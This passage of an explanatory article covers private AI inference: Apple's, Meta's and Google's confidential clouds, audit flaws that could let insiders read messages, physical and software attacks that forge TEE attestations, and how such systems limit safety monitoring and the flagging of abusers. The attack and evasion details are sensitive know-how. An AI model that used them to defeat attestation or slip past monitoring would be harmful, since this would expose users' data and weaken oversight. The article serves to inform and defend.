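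The provider could still recognise the chemist by her IP address unless a relay run by another company hides it. The relay receives her address but cannot read the request, and it removes the address before passing the request on. Her device also sends an anonymous token, which shows that she is allowed to use the service without identifying her. The relay company and the provider could still identify her if they worked together.

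Hiding who sent each request also makes it harder to spy on a particular person. Suppose an attacker controls one of 10,000 machines and each request goes to a machine at random. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would send 7,300 in a year, and the attacker would receive fewer than one on average. An attacker who could recognise that person's requests and steer them to the compromised machine would receive all 7,300.

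A measurement is useful only if somebody knows what the measured software does. Companies therefore list approved versions in a public log, where they can add entries but can't secretly remove them. WhatsApp, for example, won't connect unless the internet company Cloudflare has signed a proof that the software is in the log. Meta could still approve a harmful version, but doing so would leave a record that researchers could find.

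### Apple, Meta and Google

Three large companies already run such systems. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes one for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages, and Meta promises in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that using it will be optional. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a system that supports features including suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of recordings.

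| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's chips; Intel and Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | AMD and Nvidia chips | AMD processors and Google's AI chips |
| Kept after the session | No user data | No messages | No user data, but some features produce anonymous statistics |
| Who can inspect it | Anyone can examine the published software, though only some of the source code | Researchers can examine published software; outside firms see the model under confidentiality agreements | Auditors see the code; the public sees only checksums |
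| Handling of abuse | Anonymous credentials authorise requests | Anonymous tokens limit requests; a second model checks summaries | Anonymous tokens limit requests; safety software checks answers |

Apple has the strictest rules about its own access. Its servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so an engineer dealing with an outage has no ordinary way to copy users' requests. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server. The user's device compares each server's measurement with the public log.

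Google's phones depend more on Google. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), they connect only to servers that can use a certain key, which Google's internal systems release after checking the server's attestation. The first release did not let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, though Google plans to allow this. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the system. Its report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that Google had protected users well against malicious insiders, but that "Google, as a whole organization" could still decide to expose their data. A rogue engineer would therefore struggle to read users' data, but a government could try ordering Google to change the system.

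None of the three systems seems to report suspicious users to the company. Google's safety software checks whether an answer breaks its policies or contains copyrighted text, and Meta's second model checks the quality of summaries. Apple promises to use the data only to fulfil the request, which appears to rule out such reports. The lack of reporting may be acceptable for summarising family messages, but a general chatbot that can help with hacking or biology would need more monitoring.

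### What the reviewers found at Meta

Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined Meta's system in February 2025, before launch, with the source code and access to working machines. They found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or kept them afterwards, according to *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). But they found 28 problems, eight of them serious.

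One flaw could have let Meta identify users despite the relay. WhatsApp's app encrypted requests with a public key that it fetched from a Meta server, and fetching the key revealed the user's identity to Meta. If Meta had given one person a unique key, it could have recognised every request that person sent and directed it to a compromised machine. The rules for this kind of relay require designers to prevent such tracking. The flaw alone would not have exposed any messages, because they had another layer of encryption. Hess and colleagues rated it medium severity and recommended building the same key into every copy of the app. Meta fixed the problem.

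A more serious flaw was that attestations did not include a fresh random number. The reviewers described how dishonest engineers could have bought an ordinary AMD server chip, run Meta's genuine software on it and extracted the key with a physical attack. The engineers could then have put their own machine in Meta's network, presented the old attestation, and read users' messages without touching the protected servers.

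Another serious flaw was that the software loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to add code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. The remaining eight were minor, but one allowed the app to record some error responses from the isolated area in ordinary logs, which Meta kept for 30 or 90 days. Hess and colleagues warned that these responses might contain sensitive data. Isolation in a data centre also does not stop an app from copying text on the user's phone.

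Meta's fix for the old attestations may also be incomplete. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on attacks that divert a user's connection to a compromised machine, which the user's device accepts as genuine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the attack. A draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, lists Meta's use of the client's random number among the methods the researchers analysed. The random number shows that an attestation is new, but apparently not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection.

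### Attacks on the hardware

Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are widely used technologies for trusted execution environments. Since 2025, researchers have broken their protections with interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Equipment and time | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | Secrets protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
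| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes | Intel SGX attestation on servers with older memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | Intel SGX and TDX attestation; keys inside an AMD-protected machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts; minutes to install | Memory protection and attestation in Intel TDX; also affects Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of its developers work. The costs and times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who works on these systems.

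TEE.fail exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. While the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched an Intel processor sign a single attestation, matched the scrambled values to entries in a table the calculation used, and worked out the secret signing key. They could then sign attestations for unprotected software. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, so a user could have received proof of a protected AI chip while the model ran without protection.

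The DDRop attack uses an interposer board to discard some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data, which still decrypts normally. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes using this to switch on a debugging mode in a protected Intel machine. Under Intel's default setting, each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The attacker could then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original setting, and the machine's attestation would show no change. The attacker also needs control of the host software, but can do everything remotely after installing the board.

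In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view and planned no firmware updates. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel told them it could not fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. Under the companies' position on physical attacks, DDRop would also fall outside what they promise to protect against.

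Some newer attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows how malicious host software could read an AMD-protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to extract data from AMD's protected machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. Manufacturers can often block such software attacks with updates, but customers are at risk until the provider installs them.

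### Which attackers these flaws help

TEE.fail and DDRop are of little use to a thief who breaks into an ordinary database. If the provider keeps no text outside the isolated area, that thief finds no old conversations either. A software-only attack is a greater worry, because an intruder who took over an administrator account might be able to carry out the attack from another country.

The physical attacks are useful to a technician who can open a server, a supplier who can tamper with it before delivery, or a government that can compel the data centre to grant access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that guarded data centres make such attacks harder. This is reassuring for a bank that trusts its cloud company's guards and mainly fears hackers, but customers who want protection from the operator get much less from it, because the guards work for the operator.

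A government would probably not need to physically tamper with the hardware. The engineer's essay on physical integrity argues that a secret legal demand would be quieter and could force a cloud company to change the firmware or capture data around the isolated area. It gives National Security Letters as an example, although these do not cover conversations. The essay also suggests that governments could obtain keys from chip makers, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

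Providers can reduce some of these risks by having the user's device accept only listed machines, whose chips the provider physically controls. An attacker then cannot use a key from a chip bought elsewhere. Trail of Bits recommended this to Meta, which has since published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs. A list would not stop a technician from attacking a machine on it.

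Apple now faces this problem in Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the extension runs on Intel TDX, which both TEE.fail and DDRop broke. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of approved hardware. Parts that could leak user data need attestations based on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so forging Intel's would not necessarily be enough. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

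### What isolation leaves unsettled

A warning could do harm even with perfect isolation, because a category such as chemical weapons reveals the subject of a conversation. A narrower rule could reveal much more. If a government ordered the provider to flag everyone who entered a certain phrase, no text would need to leave the hardware, and the order would be close to a reverse prompt warrant for future conversations.

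The provider also has to know whose account to block. The relays and anonymous tokens in the three private clouds make that difficult by design. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, by contrast, must link each warning to a customer so that OpenAI can act on it. A provider could put an encrypted account number inside each request and have the software release it only after several flags. Users' anonymity would then depend on that rule staying the same.

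Attestation lets users check which rules are running if the rules are part of the measured software, but not whether the rules are fair. An update could add a category or lower a threshold. Researchers might spot the change in a public log, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry. Trail of Bits advised Meta to set a maximum delay too, and to have an independent reviewer examine any version it could not release in time.

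Publishing detection rules in full would help attackers practise evading them. Outside firms could examine the rules under confidentiality agreements, as Meta arranges for its private model files, but ordinary users would have to trust those firms.

Tetali presented OpenAI's work on these problems at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The aim is to keep strong safeguards "without making routine human access the default". This leaves room for human access in unusual cases, and someone has to decide which cases qualify. Another challenge Tetali lists is trust boundaries, meaning which people, companies and machines a user still has to rely on.

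If the chemist appealed a flag by sending her own copy of the conversation, the provider would need to know that she had not edited it. The isolated software could give her a signed checksum of each exchange to prove that her copy was complete and unchanged. This would not help someone who had deleted the conversation.

Deleting conversations also limits what engineers can check after a failure. When Anthropic discovered that its contractors' biology classifiers had been off, it could run a new classifier over old transcripts. This would be impossible in a system that deletes everything after each reply, as Apple's does.

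Such a system also cannot recognise an attack spread over several weeks or accounts. To detect one, the software could keep an encrypted record of past flags in ordinary storage, using a key that only approved software could obtain. But each new version would need that key, so whoever approves updates could approve one that leaks the record. A dishonest operator could also restore an old copy of the record to hide recent flags, unless the software could reliably tell which copy was the latest.

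### Computing on encrypted data and running models locally

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust isolated hardware, because the computer calculates on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. Anderson and colleagues judged the best known methods many orders of magnitude too inefficient for AI. Even with a 10,000-fold slowdown, an answer that now takes two seconds would take more than five and a half hours. If computing costs rose in proportion, a one-cent request would cost $100.

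Another method splits the computation among several independent companies, so none of them can read the text unless enough of them cooperate. Anderson and colleagues considered this infeasible for AI too. These techniques can handle simple tasks such as making a digital signature, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation.

Encrypted computing would also make monitoring harder. A safety classifier could calculate a score, but the score would also be encrypted, so the provider could not read it without the user's cooperation.

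The practical alternative is to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the user's own computer, so that prompts never reach an AI provider. A small model can run on a computer the user already owns, so the extra cost may be little more than electricity. Apple also processes requests on the user's device when it can, and uses its private cloud for those that need a larger model.

Large models need much more expensive equipment. Suppose a suitable server costs $300,000 and lasts three years. That is $100,000 a year before electricity and staff, or $100 per person at a company with 1,000 users but $20,000 per person at a law firm with five. Mortensen (2025), whose company offers a private cloud service as an alternative, calls self-hosting "prohibitively expensive" in *Introducing OpenPCC*. That description fits the law firm better than the large company.

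Running a model locally removes the provider's monitoring, for criminals as well as for people with private medical questions. No provider can notice a pattern across accounts, cut off access or report a threat. Conversations can still be stolen or seized from the user's machine, and an employer that runs the model for its staff can keep whatever logs it likes.
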